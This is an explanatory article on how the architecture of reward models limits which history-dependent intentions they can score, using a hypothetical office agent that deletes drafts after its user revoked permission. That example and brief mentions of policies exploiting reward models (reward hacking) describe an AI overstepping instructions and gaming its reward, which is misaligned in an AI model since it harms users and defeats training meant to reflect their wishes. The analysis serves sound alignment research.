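# How the architecture of a reward model limits which human intentions it can represent

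## Reward models, histories and what it means to represent an intention

A reward model is a neural network that scores the behaviour of an AI system, so that training can push the system towards what people want. Developers collect judgements from people or other AI systems about which of two behaviours is better, and fit the network to those judgements. The AI system being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing the next action or piece of text. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward model as a proxy for the designer's intentions, so that if the proxy is good, a policy that collects a lot of reward also does what the designer meant.

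Many intentions depend on what happened earlier. Suppose an office agent is tidying a shared drive. At step 12 its user permits it to delete old files, and at step 40 the user tells it to stop deleting. The agent continues with other work, and at step 440 it deletes a folder of drafts. The same deletion at step 30 would have been fine. A reward model should score this log below one in which the agent left the drafts alone. To do that, its score has to depend on the message sent 400 steps before the deletion and on whether any message in between lifted the ban. The full sequence of messages, actions and results up to some point is a history, and a finished history is a trajectory.

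### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled learning from human comparisons up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. A network learned to predict the picks by giving each moment of a clip a reward and adding the rewards up. For the robots, each reward depended only on the current observation and action. For Atari, it depended on the last four observations, and the authors noted in a footnote that a reward could depend on the whole sequence instead. Reward models for language models usually read the whole text and give it a single score.

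The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives histories A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

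$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose that in log A the office agent leaves the drafts alone, in log B it deletes them, and the rater prefers A. Early in training, the reward model might give the tidier drive a higher score, with A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is then 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training adjusts the weights to raise r(A) and lower r(B). If the scores end up reversed, the probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the strength of this adjustment for each pair as one minus the predicted probability of the correct choice. Here it shrinks from 0.69 to 0.31, and it goes to zero as that probability approaches one.

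The formula uses only the difference between two scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. A reward model therefore ranks histories and assigns distances between them. An intention is also a ranking of histories, at least for the purpose of training, and a reward model represents the intention when its scores put histories in the same order.

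A missed distinction is a pair of histories that get the same score from the reward model even though one fits the intention better. Equal scores give a predicted probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Training then pushes strongly to separate the scores, but it can't succeed if no setting of the weights would make them differ. Errors by raters are a different problem. A rater who skims a log of 440 steps may overlook the message at step 40 and prefer log B, and the network then learns the wrong ranking even if its architecture could represent the right one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for some carelessness by assuming that one answer in ten was random.

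### From scores to a changed policy

Once the reward model exists, the policy produces new behaviour, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the policy answers the same prompt 16 times. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Many set-ups also penalise the policy for drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy of itself.

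An example with four logs shows how a missed distinction affects the update. Suppose the reward model gives 0.9 to two tidy logs, one in which the agent respects the ban and one in which it deletes the drafts, and 0.1 to two sloppy logs. The average is 0.5, so each tidy log has an advantage of +0.4 and each sloppy log −0.4. The update therefore strengthens the forbidden deletion as much as the permitted behaviour.

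The score is also coarse. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes outcome rewards, which give one number at the last step and zero at every earlier one, from rewards for each step. With an outcome reward, hundreds of actions in the office agent's log share one number, so the algorithm has no direct evidence that step 440 was the one that mattered.

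### Scalar reward models and generative judges

A scalar reward model reads a history once and outputs one number. It starts as an ordinary language model, whose last component turns internal vectors into probabilities for the next word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how researchers replaced that component with a projection to a single number in their work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their models could take in about 2,000 tokens, far too few for the office agent's log. The most common design today computes the score from the vector at the last token of the text.

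A generative judge keeps the whole language model and writes a verdict in response to a prompt containing instructions and one or two histories. Some judges write only the verdict, and the training code may use the probability of a word such as "yes" as the reward. Others first write out reasoning, which they can use in reaching the verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) calls the two kinds Answer-Only and Thinking. An Answer-Only judge is computationally close to a scalar model, since it gives its verdict immediately after reading the history once.

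Researchers have not settled whether scalar or generative models make better rewards. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that scalar models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little up to 70 billion, while generative models improved a great deal between 7 and 32 billion. *RRC* (2026) compared both types on the same preference data. The generative model ranked responses clearly better, but its verdicts were awkward to convert into the numerical score that reinforcement learning needs. Raychev and colleagues trained judges of up to 14 billion parameters for creative writing. Thinking judges, which write out their reasoning, were more accurate on fixed test pairs at every size, but policies trained with Answer-Only judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so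 the result doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, and the ratings came from another learned model.

In 2026 developers use all of these methods side by side. Baldo and colleagues describe checks by program as the standard reward where they are possible, as with unit tests for code or answers in mathematics. For work that no program can check, many developers now give a generative judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, dropped scalar reward models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the network under training also serves as the generative judge of trajectories on hard-to-verify tasks. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, also used generative judges in the preference training of the models in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The Chinese model in *GLM-5* (2026) was trained with a mixture of fixed rules, outcome reward models and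 generative judges. *GLM-5* reports that the outcome models were efficient and low in variance but easier for a policy to exploit, while the judges were more robust but noisier.

Scalar reward models are still used where quality is hard to write down. Baldo and colleagues used them for clinical counselling and fiction, arguing that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. This also matters for the office agent. A few lines of code can check the log if permissions arrive as button clicks, but a learned model has to read a sentence like "leave the drafts for now, I may need them". The reward then depends on what that model can do with a long history.

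### What a transformer does with a log

Most language models, and so most reward models, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model uses 4,096 numbers per token. The network then updates all the vectors together in a series of layers.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, compares the vector at one position with the vectors at earlier positions and assigns each of them a weight. The weights are positive and add up to one. The layer then adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the vector. Attention can give a large weight to a token 400 steps back as directly as to a neighbouring one. Models for very long texts reduce the computation this requires. DeepSeek-V4, for example, compresses much of the older material before attending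 to it. The second part of the layer transforms each vector separately.

Developers fix the number of layers when they build the model. DeepSeek-V4 comes in versions with 43 and 61 layers, and its developers trained it on sequences of up to a million tokens. A longer history gives each layer more vectors to process at the same time, but it doesn't add layers. A scalar reward model therefore revises its vectors a fixed number of times each time it reads the log, then computes the score from a single vector. Some current models are not pure transformers. Nemotron 3.5 Super, which appears in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), combines transformer layers with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary from one token to the next.

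### Five intentions

An architecture is easier to analyse with exact rules than with a wish such as "respect the user's instructions". The five rules below apply to logs in which someone has already reduced each message or action to a simple event. A real reward model must also do that reduction, and may make mistakes there too.

| Rule | A log that obeys it | A log that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
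| Order rule: delete nothing before the first backup | read, back up, delete, delete | read, delete, back up, delete |
| Tally rule: at no point more deletions than approvals | approve, delete, approve, delete | approve, delete, delete, approve |
| Latest-word rule: delete only while the most recent grant-or-revoke message is a grant | revoke, grant, delete | grant, revoke, delete |
| Toggle rule: a setting that each press flips must end in the position it started in | press, read, press, read | press, read, press, press |
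| Swap rule: after many swaps among five items, each must end in its own place | swap 1–2, swap 2–3, swap 2–3, swap 1–2 | swap 1–2, swap 2–3, swap 1–2, swap 2–3 |

The office agent broke the latest-word rule. The tally rule fits an office where each approval covers one deletion. In the log that breaks it, the agent has made two deletions with only one approval by the third event, and the next approval comes too late. A toggle could be mail forwarding, which the agent switches off for a job and has to switch on again. For the swap rule, suppose five reports A, B, C, D and E are in five numbered slots, and "swap 1–2" exchanges the reports in slots 1 and 2. In the log that follows the rule, every report ends up back in its original slot. The other log contains the same four swaps in a different order, which leaves the reports as C, A, B, D, E.

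In every row except the toggle rule, the two logs contain exactly the same events. A reward model whose score depended only on how often each event occurs would give both logs the same score, so it would miss the distinction in each of those rows.

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state according to a fixed table. The automaton for the latest-word rule needs three states: "closed", "open" and "broken". It starts in "closed", on the assumption that the agent has no permission until someone grants it. From "closed", a grant leads to "open" and a deletion leads to "broken". From "open", a revocation leads back to "closed", while a deletion changes nothing. Every other event leaves the state unchanged, so the automaton never leaves "broken" once it gets there. A log obeys the rule if the automaton finishes in "closed" or "open".

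In the office agent's log, the grant at step 12 moves the automaton to "open" and the revocation at step 40 moves it to "closed". It stays there through the next 399 events, until the deletion at step 440 moves it to "broken". However long the log is, the automaton stores only which of the three states it is in. The toggle rule needs two states, and the swap rule needs 120, one for each arrangement of five items. The tally rule has no finite automaton, because the surplus of approvals can grow without limit and a finite machine eventually runs out of states to record it.

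Automata are useful here because a transformer, like an automaton, takes in a string of symbols and produces a result. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes research that compares the two on that basis. But the automaton takes 440 small steps in a row, one for each event, while the transformer updates all the positions at once, layer by layer.

### Expressible, learned, and still correct on longer histories

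A reward model can fail on any of these rules for three separate reasons, and the remedies differ.

An intention is expressible in an architecture if some setting of the weights computes it correctly, whether or not training finds that setting. If none exists, more data won't help, and the developer needs a different architecture or some outside aid. A large enough network could in principle memorise every history up to a given length, so theorists study strings of unlimited length. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) surveys this work and distinguishes expressivity from trainability. It covers transformers in general, so applying such results to a reward model is an inference from the shared architecture. The inference is fairly safe for a scalar model, which is a transformer with a different last component.

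Whether training finds a correct setting depends heavily on the comparisons. Suppose that in the training data for the latest-word rule, every rejected log contains a revocation and no preferred log does. A reward model that marks down any log with a revocation fits the data perfectly, but it will also mark down "revoke, grant, delete", which obeys the rule. Including a comparison in which a rater prefers that log to "grant, revoke, delete" would expose the mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that the choice of rejected examples determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

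Length generalization means staying correct on sequences longer than those in training. A network might learn to use only the last 100 events. It would never make an error on training logs of 60 events, but it would miss the revocation in the office agent's log. Logs for testing reward models on agents are still fairly short. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of tool-using trajectories that run from 2 to 64 turns, averaging 10.6. A network that follows the rule and one that uses only the last 100 events could both score perfectly on histories of that length.

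## How a reward model turns a history into a score

The simplest way to score a history is to give every step a number and add the numbers up. Christiano and colleagues did this with their robot clips. Each number there was a Markov reward, meaning that it depended only on the current state and action. The state is whatever description of the present situation the reward function receives. The total for a history is its return:

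$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the office agent's state is a list of the files on the shared drive. Deleting the drafts at step 30 and deleting them at step 440 then involve the same state and action, so R gives both deletions the same number. The list doesn't include the user's message at step 40, so no choice of R can take that message into account.

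### Intentions that no sum of step rewards can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a designer can convey through Markov rewards when the environment, its states and its discount factor are fixed. It considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies that may leave some pairs unranked, and a similar ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. A reward function expresses the first kind if all the acceptable policies are optimal and every other policy does worse. It expresses the other two if the returns it produces match the ranking. The main theorem is that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

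On a grid where the state is the agent's position, four policies satisfy the instruction "always move the same direction": always left, always right, always up and always down. A position doesn't reveal which way the agent was moving before, so a Markov reward, which depends only on the position and the next move, can't distinguish going straight from turning. No such reward makes these four policies better than all the others.

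The proof of the theorem uses a smaller case with two states and two actions, in which the agent should choose each action in exactly one state. An office version is an agent that must send a daily report once, either in the morning or in the evening. The state is the time of day, and in each slot the agent can send (action 1) or hold (action 2). Write V₁₂ for the value, or expected return, of the policy that sends in the morning and holds in the evening, and so on for the other three. The slots come round whatever the agent does, so every policy visits them equally often. With d for the discounted number of visits to a slot, each value has the form

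$$V_{ij} = d_{\text{morning}}\,R(\text{morning}, i) + d_{\text{evening}}\,R(\text{evening}, j)$$

Adding the values of the two good policies uses each of the four rewards once. So does adding the values of the two bad ones, the policy that sends twice and the policy that never sends. Therefore

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

If both good policies are optimal with value V\*, the right-hand side equals 2V\*. Neither bad policy can exceed V\*, so each must equal it, and the agent that sends two reports or none is also optimal. The equation also rules out a reward that merely ranks both good policies above both bad ones, because two larger numbers can't have the same sum as two smaller ones. For example, a reward of 1 for each report gives the good policies one point per day, but it gives the policy that sends two reports two points. Abel and colleagues point out that the two-state case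 is inexpressible for any discount factor and any transitions between states.

Tasks that no Markov reward can express are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues devised an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a task or reports that none exists. It turns the task into a set of linear inequalities and solves them in polynomial time. The researchers tested it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each of many settings, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks could not be expressed. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

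Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, found the same limit in three families of practical tasks:

- With several objectives, a single Markov reward can express only a fixed weighted sum of them. It can't express "do as much as possible of one thing, provided that another stays above a threshold", except in degenerate cases.
- With aversion to risk, the designer wants to replace the return by a curved function of it, so that a sure 5 points beats an even chance of 11 or nothing. For discount factors of 0.5 or more, no Markov reward has such a curved return if it must hold for every conceivable trajectory.
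- Some instructions concern what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A suitable reward exists for any one known environment, but no single reward works in all of them.

The best reason to discount these results, also in their paper, is that some Markov reward can always make a given policy optimal if that policy picks a definite action in each state. The limits appear when the reward must also rank the alternatives correctly. Skalse and Abate consider the ranking more important, because training in a complex environment rarely reaches the optimum and the reward has to guide the choice among imperfect policies. This applies to reward models for language models, since the training algorithm compares a handful of flawed attempts.

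### A memory added to the state

The daily report is easy to reward correctly once the state records whether the morning report went out. The reward for sending a report in the evening can then be positive if none has gone out and negative otherwise. Theorists call a decision problem whose reward depends on the history a non-Markovian reward decision process. The standard remedy is to find a summary of the history that, together with the present state, is enough to compute the reward.

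*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) summarises the history with a finite automaton. A reward machine is this automaton plus a rule that assigns a reward function to each transition. A separate labelling function detects which relevant events have just occurred in the environment. At each step, the machine uses those events to update its state and determine the reward. One example in the paper rewards an agent for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. Its machine has four states, "no coffee yet", "carrying coffee", "decoration broken" and "delivered", and gives a reward of 1 for the transition from "carrying coffee" to "delivered".

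The automaton for the latest-word rule becomes a reward machine if the transition into "broken" pays −1 and every other transition pays 0. The two logs that illustrated the rule then come apart:

| Log | State after event 1 | State after event 2 | State after event 3 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| revoke, grant, delete | closed | open | open | 0 |
| grant, revoke, delete | open | closed | broken | −1 |

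Both logs end with the same deletion, but their rewards differ because the machine is in the "open" state before the deletion in one log and in the "closed" state in the other. The reward is Markov in the files on the drive and the machine's state together, but not in the files alone. The policy also needs both as input, because an agent that observes only the files can't obey the rule, however good its reward is.

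Toro Icarte and colleagues also state which rewards their machines can express. A machine with one state can express every Markov reward. With more states, a machine can distinguish histories by patterns that a regular expression can describe, the same patterns that finite automata recognise. Reward machines can therefore express four of the five example rules, but not the tally rule, which has no finite automaton. If the surplus of approvals could never exceed 100, a machine with 102 states could express the tally rule, with one state for each surplus from 0 to 100 and one for "broken".

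A reward machine relies on its labelling function to detect events correctly, and in the office log that function would have to recognise a revocation written in ordinary prose. A designer also has to write the machine, which requires stating the intention exactly.

### Learning what to remember

A reward model can instead learn the memory from judged trajectories. Let h be a hidden state, a short list of numbers that a learned function δ updates at every step:

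$$h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t), \qquad r_{t+1} = R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})$$

This has the same structure as a reward machine, except that training finds both δ and R, and h can vary continuously. Researchers built such reward models with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that processes a sequence one step at a time, and tested them on five simulated tasks. In four, an agent moves around a square and earns reward inside a treasure zone. The reward model receives only the agent's position, but the true reward also depends on what happened earlier. In the fifth, an adaptation of the Lunar Lander game, a craft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover.

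A program with access to the true reward, rather than a human rater, labelled each trajectory with its total reward. The reward models had to predict these totals and infer the reward at each step from the totals alone. The baseline had no memory. It predicted a reward for each position and added these up. One LSTM design processed the whole trajectory and predicted the total from its final hidden state. Another predicted a reward at every step from the hidden state and the current input, then added the rewards up. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted totals on test trajectories.

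| Task | What the reward depends on besides the current state | No memory | LSTM, total from the final state | LSTM, reward at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | whether 50 steps have passed | 130.8 | 3.15 | 0.61 |
| Moving | where the treasure zone has drifted to | 22.2 | 13.0 | 5.31 |
| Key | whether the agent has picked up a key | 7.76 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Charger | how long the agent has spent charging | 7.78 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
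| Lunar Lander | whether the craft has spent 50 steps on the pad | 2.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The figures are averages over ten runs, except for Lunar Lander, where they are averages over the best five. Memory reduced the error in every task, and by a factor of five or more in most. A third LSTM design, which computed each reward from the hidden state without direct access to the current input, had larger errors in every task than those in the last column.

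A preliminary test used a rule similar to the toggle rule. Each press flipped a hidden switch, and a step's value counted only while the switch was on. On sequences of 10 to 20 steps, the memoryless model had an error of 3.34 and the best LSTM had an error of 0.14. In a control version where the switch's position was visible at every step, the memoryless model's error was only 0.03. Its failure on the hidden switch therefore came from missing information, which more training would not have supplied.

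A model can predict the total reward correctly and still assign the wrong rewards to individual steps. On the Timer task, the LSTM that predicted from its final state got the totals nearly right, but the step rewards that the researchers extracted from it had a mean squared error of 101.8, compared with 0.217 for the memoryless model and 0.073 for the best LSTM. Of these designs, the one that predicts from its final state is the most similar to a scalar reward model for language.

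The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards, with the reward model's hidden state as part of each agent's input, and evaluated them using the true rewards. The LSTM with a reward at every step produced the best agents overall. Its agents were the only ones that reliably learned to hover on Lunar Lander. On Lunar Lander and Timer, they outperformed agents trained on the true reward with the true hidden information, apparently because the learned hidden state was easier to use. Agents that received the true reward without the hidden information did poorly, as the theory predicts.

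These results came from favourable conditions. The labels were exact totals, which carry much more information than a choice between two logs. The researchers limited the hidden state to two numbers because they knew in advance that two would suffice. They did test wrong labels by swapping the totals of some trajectories. On all measures but one, they had to swap at least 30 per cent before the best LSTM was as inaccurate as the memoryless model with perfect labels. But every trajectory in the four navigation tasks had 100 steps, in both training and testing, so the experiment did not test longer histories.

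### Weighting the steps

Adding up step rewards involves another assumption, that every step counts equally in a rater's judgement. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, dropped it along with the Markov assumption. Their reward model scores a segment of H steps as

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t$$

and converts the difference between two scores into a predicted preference in the usual way. The reward r̂ at step t depends on every step up to t. The weight w at step t depends on the entire segment, including what comes afterwards. A transformer that looks only backwards produces a vector for each step, and a final attention layer that looks in both directions converts those vectors into rewards and weights. The weights are averages of attention weights, so they are positive and add up to one.

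Because the weights add up to one, the score is a weighted average, and a single event in a long segment may barely change it. For example, a log of 440 steps might have a reward of −1 at the forbidden deletion and 0 everywhere else. With equal weights, it scores only 0.002 below an obedient log, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the obedient log is 0.501. If the layer puts a weight of 0.9 on the deletion, that probability rises to 0.71. Learned weights therefore let the model reproduce the preferences of a rater who cares mostly about one moment.

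Kim and colleagues compared three reward models trained on the same preferences from real people: their own, an LSTM reward of the type just described, and a Markov reward. They then trained agents on each reward, with eight runs per task, and averaged the results within three groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Markov reward | LSTM reward | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
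| Maze navigation | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Simulated walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm manipulation | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The transformer came first in every group, by a wide margin in the mazes. But on the robot arm the LSTM did worse than the Markov reward, so adding memory doesn't always improve a reward model that learns from real raters. The three models also differ in more than one respect, so the comparison doesn't show how much the memory, the weights and the transformer itself each contributed.

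In use, the trained model is less sensitive to history than the formula suggests. When it supplies rewards for training an agent, it receives only the last H steps and outputs the unweighted reward for the current step. If a revocation happened more than H steps ago, the model can't take it into account, just as a Markov reward model couldn't.

### When the reward model reads everything

A scalar reward model for a language-model agent normally receives the whole log, so the state is effectively the history itself. The two-state counterexample then no longer applies, because a function of the whole history can give 1 to days with one report and 0 to all others. Histories that a Markov reward cannot distinguish are different inputs to this reward model, so it is mathematically possible for the model to give them different scores.

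Developers can still reintroduce the Markov limit through the way they use a model. If a pipeline cuts a long log into pieces and scores each piece separately, no score can account for what happened in the other pieces. Scoring a history also only partly solves the problem of representing instructions about what the agent could do. A log records that the agent moved a folder to the recycle bin, but whether the user could have restored it depends on how the drive works, and a reward model would need that information from another source.

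A reward model that takes the whole log as input is still limited by what its network can compute from the log and what it learns to compute. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards based on history partly because they are hard to learn, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With five types of event, there are about 10³⁰⁷ different logs of 440 events, so any set of comparisons covers only a tiny fraction of them. The scores of the rest depend on which regularities the architecture can represent and which of those training favours.

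The calculation has a narrow exit, the vector at the last token. If **h** is that vector, the score is a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant:

$$r = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b$$

Training sets the weights **u** and the constant b, and they are the same for every log. If two logs produce the same **h**, they get the same score, and the distinction between them is lost. Different vectors are necessary but not always sufficient. Suppose that the agent may press a switch in the morning, in the evening, at both times or not at all, and that it must leave the switch as it found it. Let one number in **h** be 1 if there was a morning press and 0 otherwise, let another do the same for the evening, and let the rest of **h** be the same for all four logs. Every log then has its own vector. But the score is a constant plus one amount for each press, so

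$$r(\text{both}) + r(\text{neither}) = r(\text{morning only}) + r(\text{evening only})$$

This is the same equation that ruled out the daily report, so the two obedient logs can't both score above the two disobedient ones. The obstacle is now in the final sum over the vector instead of in the steps of the history, and the network can get around it. An earlier layer can combine the two presses into one number that is 1 when the switch ends up where it started, and the final sum can then use that number. A reward model must therefore do its tracking before the final sum and produce a result that a weighted sum can use, which is easy for two presses and much harder for hundreds.

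### Preferences that run in a circle

Some preferences are out of reach even for a network that computes everything perfectly, because the output is a single number per log. Suppose three people judge three logs. In log A the agent was quick, in B it was tidy and in C it was cautious. The first person ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Scores that agreed with all three majorities would have to satisfy

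$$r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$$

which is impossible. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best that Bradley-Terry training can do is to give all three logs the same score, with an average loss of 0.693. A model that predicted the true proportion of two thirds would reach 0.637.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos et al., 2023) proposes learning a preference model that takes two responses together and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent the circle because its three predictions need not come from three separate scores. There is no longer a highest-scoring response to aim for, so the goal of training is instead a Nash equilibrium, here a policy whose responses win at least half the time on average against those of any other policy. In the example, that policy produces A, B and C equally often. A generative judge that reads two histories at once can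 also give circular verdicts, but the circle disappears again if the training code converts the verdicts into one number per history. A, B and C each win half their comparisons on average, so all three get the same reward.

None of the five example rules can produce a circle, since each one divides logs into those that obey it and those that don't. Circles become a concern when a reward model has to combine several people or several criteria. More layers or a better memory for the log would not help with circles.

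### Reading the score from the model's own probabilities

Developers can also obtain a reward without adding any new component. Any language model that has gone through preference training defines an implicit reward, which compares the probability it gives to a response y after a prompt x with the probability from a frozen reference copy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

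Here β is a constant that sets the scale. Direct preference optimisation, a popular training method, fits this quantity to human comparisons with the same loss as an ordinary reward model. The logarithm is a sum over the tokens of the response, and each term depends on all the text before it, so the implicit reward isn't Markov either. The implicit reward uses the same layers and data as a reward model with a dedicated output and differs only in the last stage.

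That last stage affects what the model learns. Razin and colleagues, in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2026), found that implicit rewards generalize worse than rewards from a dedicated head, the weighted sum described above. They trace the gap to a heavier reliance on the exact tokens of a response. The mechanism is easiest to follow with responses of a single token. A language model has an output vector **U** for each token in its vocabulary, and it computes a token's probability from the product of that vector with the vector **h** of the prompt. When two tokens A and B compete, the normalising terms cancel:

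$$\ln \pi(A \mid x) - \ln \pi(B \mid x) = (\mathbf{U}_A - \mathbf{U}_B) \cdot \mathbf{h}(x)$$

Suppose the layers stay fixed and only the last stage is trained. With an implicit reward, a comparison between "yes" and "no" changes the output vectors of those two tokens and no others. If "sure" and "never" don't occur in the training data, their vectors stay the same as in the reference copy, so the implicit reward gives them equal scores. A dedicated head instead applies one set of weights to a vector that represents the prompt and the response together. If the layers give "sure" a vector similar to that of "yes", raising the score of "yes" also raises the score of "sure".

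In practice, training changes the layers too, so an implicit reward can learn more than this simplified case allows. The experimental results were still consistent with the explanation. When Razin and colleagues tested both types on paraphrased or translated responses, the dedicated head was usually more accurate, and it tended to be more accurate on ordinary test data too. When the subject changed, such as from general chat to mathematics or code, the implicit reward did about as well or better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that implicit rewards are simply worse at judging. Razin and colleagues also tested whether an implicit reward fails because it has to be able to generate a good answer before it can recognise one. They trained models to recognise valid round trips through a network of points, a task in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The implicit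 reward learned to check the routes without becoming able to produce them.

For the office agent, dependence on exact wording would matter most where the same fact can be worded differently in a log. An agent may end its work with "I did not delete the drafts" or with "the drafts folder is still in place". Razin and colleagues did not study long agent logs, but their results suggest that an implicit reward trained on one wording is less likely to carry over to the other. Such a failure would not show whether the layers had tracked the permission correctly, since a dedicated head on the same layers might have read it out.

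## What a network can compute in one reading of a history

A reward model has a fixed number of layers to work out what happened in the log before it computes the final weighted sum. Within a layer, the result at event 300 can't depend on the result at event 299, only on the output of earlier layers. If each step of a task needs the result of the previous step, and each layer computes one step, a model with 43 layers can compute only 43 steps, however long the log is. A transformer can therefore apply the latest-word rule to the office agent's 440 events only if it can find the answer without processing them one by one.

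A small fixed number of layers is enough to compute four of the five example rules on logs of any length. No fixed number is likely to be enough for the swap rule at every length, but a large model can have enough layers for many logs of practical size.

### Transformers as shallow circuits

Theorists make this limit precise with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates without loops, where each gate takes in some bits and outputs one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen in order. A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least a fixed number k of its inputs are 1, and a majority gate is a threshold gate with k just over half the number of inputs. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Each input length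 n has its own circuit, and as n grows, the depth stays the same and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. TC0 includes sorting, multiplication and division.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0. In an attention step, each position compares its vector with the others, turns the results into weights and adds up the weighted vectors. Threshold gates can do all of this in constant depth because each gate can take in any number of bits at once. One layer therefore corresponds to a circuit whose depth doesn't depend on the history's length, and 61 layers correspond to a circuit 61 times as deep, which is still a constant depth.

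The proof assumes that the network stores each number with a precision proportional to log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the history. The base-2 logarithm is about 13 for 10,000 tokens and 20 for a million. This precision is enough to store the position of any token but not to pack the whole history into one vector. Earlier proofs that transformers can run any algorithm assumed infinite precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the limit still holds at levels of precision far beyond practical use.

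Michael Hahn found the first limit of this kind in 2020, for a simplified transformer whose attention picks out single positions. As Merrill and Sabharwal recount, such a network can't determine whether most of the bits are 1 in strings of every length. It also can't determine whether the number of 1s is odd, so it couldn't apply the tally rule or the toggle rule to logs of every length. Real transformers average over many positions, which allows them to count.

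### Four rules that need only a few layers

To check the order rule, one layer attends from each deletion to all earlier positions and flags the deletion if none of them contains a backup. The next layer attends from the last token to the whole log to detect any flags.

The latest-word rule needs a different search. From each deletion, the network attends only to grants and revocations, and it favors later positions so strongly that the most recent message gets nearly all the weight. It then flags the deletion unless that message is a grant. The 399 events between the revocation and the deletion in the office agent's log therefore add no steps to the computation.

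A network can check the tally rule using averages. Suppose an approval counts as +1, a deletion as −1 and any other event as 0. If each position gives equal weight to itself and every earlier position, its average is the number of approvals minus the number of deletions, divided by the number of events so far. For the log "approve, delete, delete, approve", the averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The negative average at the third position marks the violation, even though the later approval brings the final average back to 0. At the end of a 440-event log, a deficit of one approval gives an average of −1/440. The network must distinguish that from zero, so the precision it needs grows with the length of the log.

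The toggle rule requires the network to decide whether the number of presses is even. Let T₁ be 1 if there was at least one press and 0 otherwise, let T₂ do the same for at least two presses, and so on. The alternating sum

$$T_1 - T_2 + T_3 - T_4 + \dots$$

is 1 for an odd number of presses and 0 for an even number. Three presses give 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. A circuit can compute all the T values in parallel and needs only one more step to combine them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, give a version for transformers: seven layers that divide one small whole number by another and return the remainder. Dividing the number of presses by two then answers the question.

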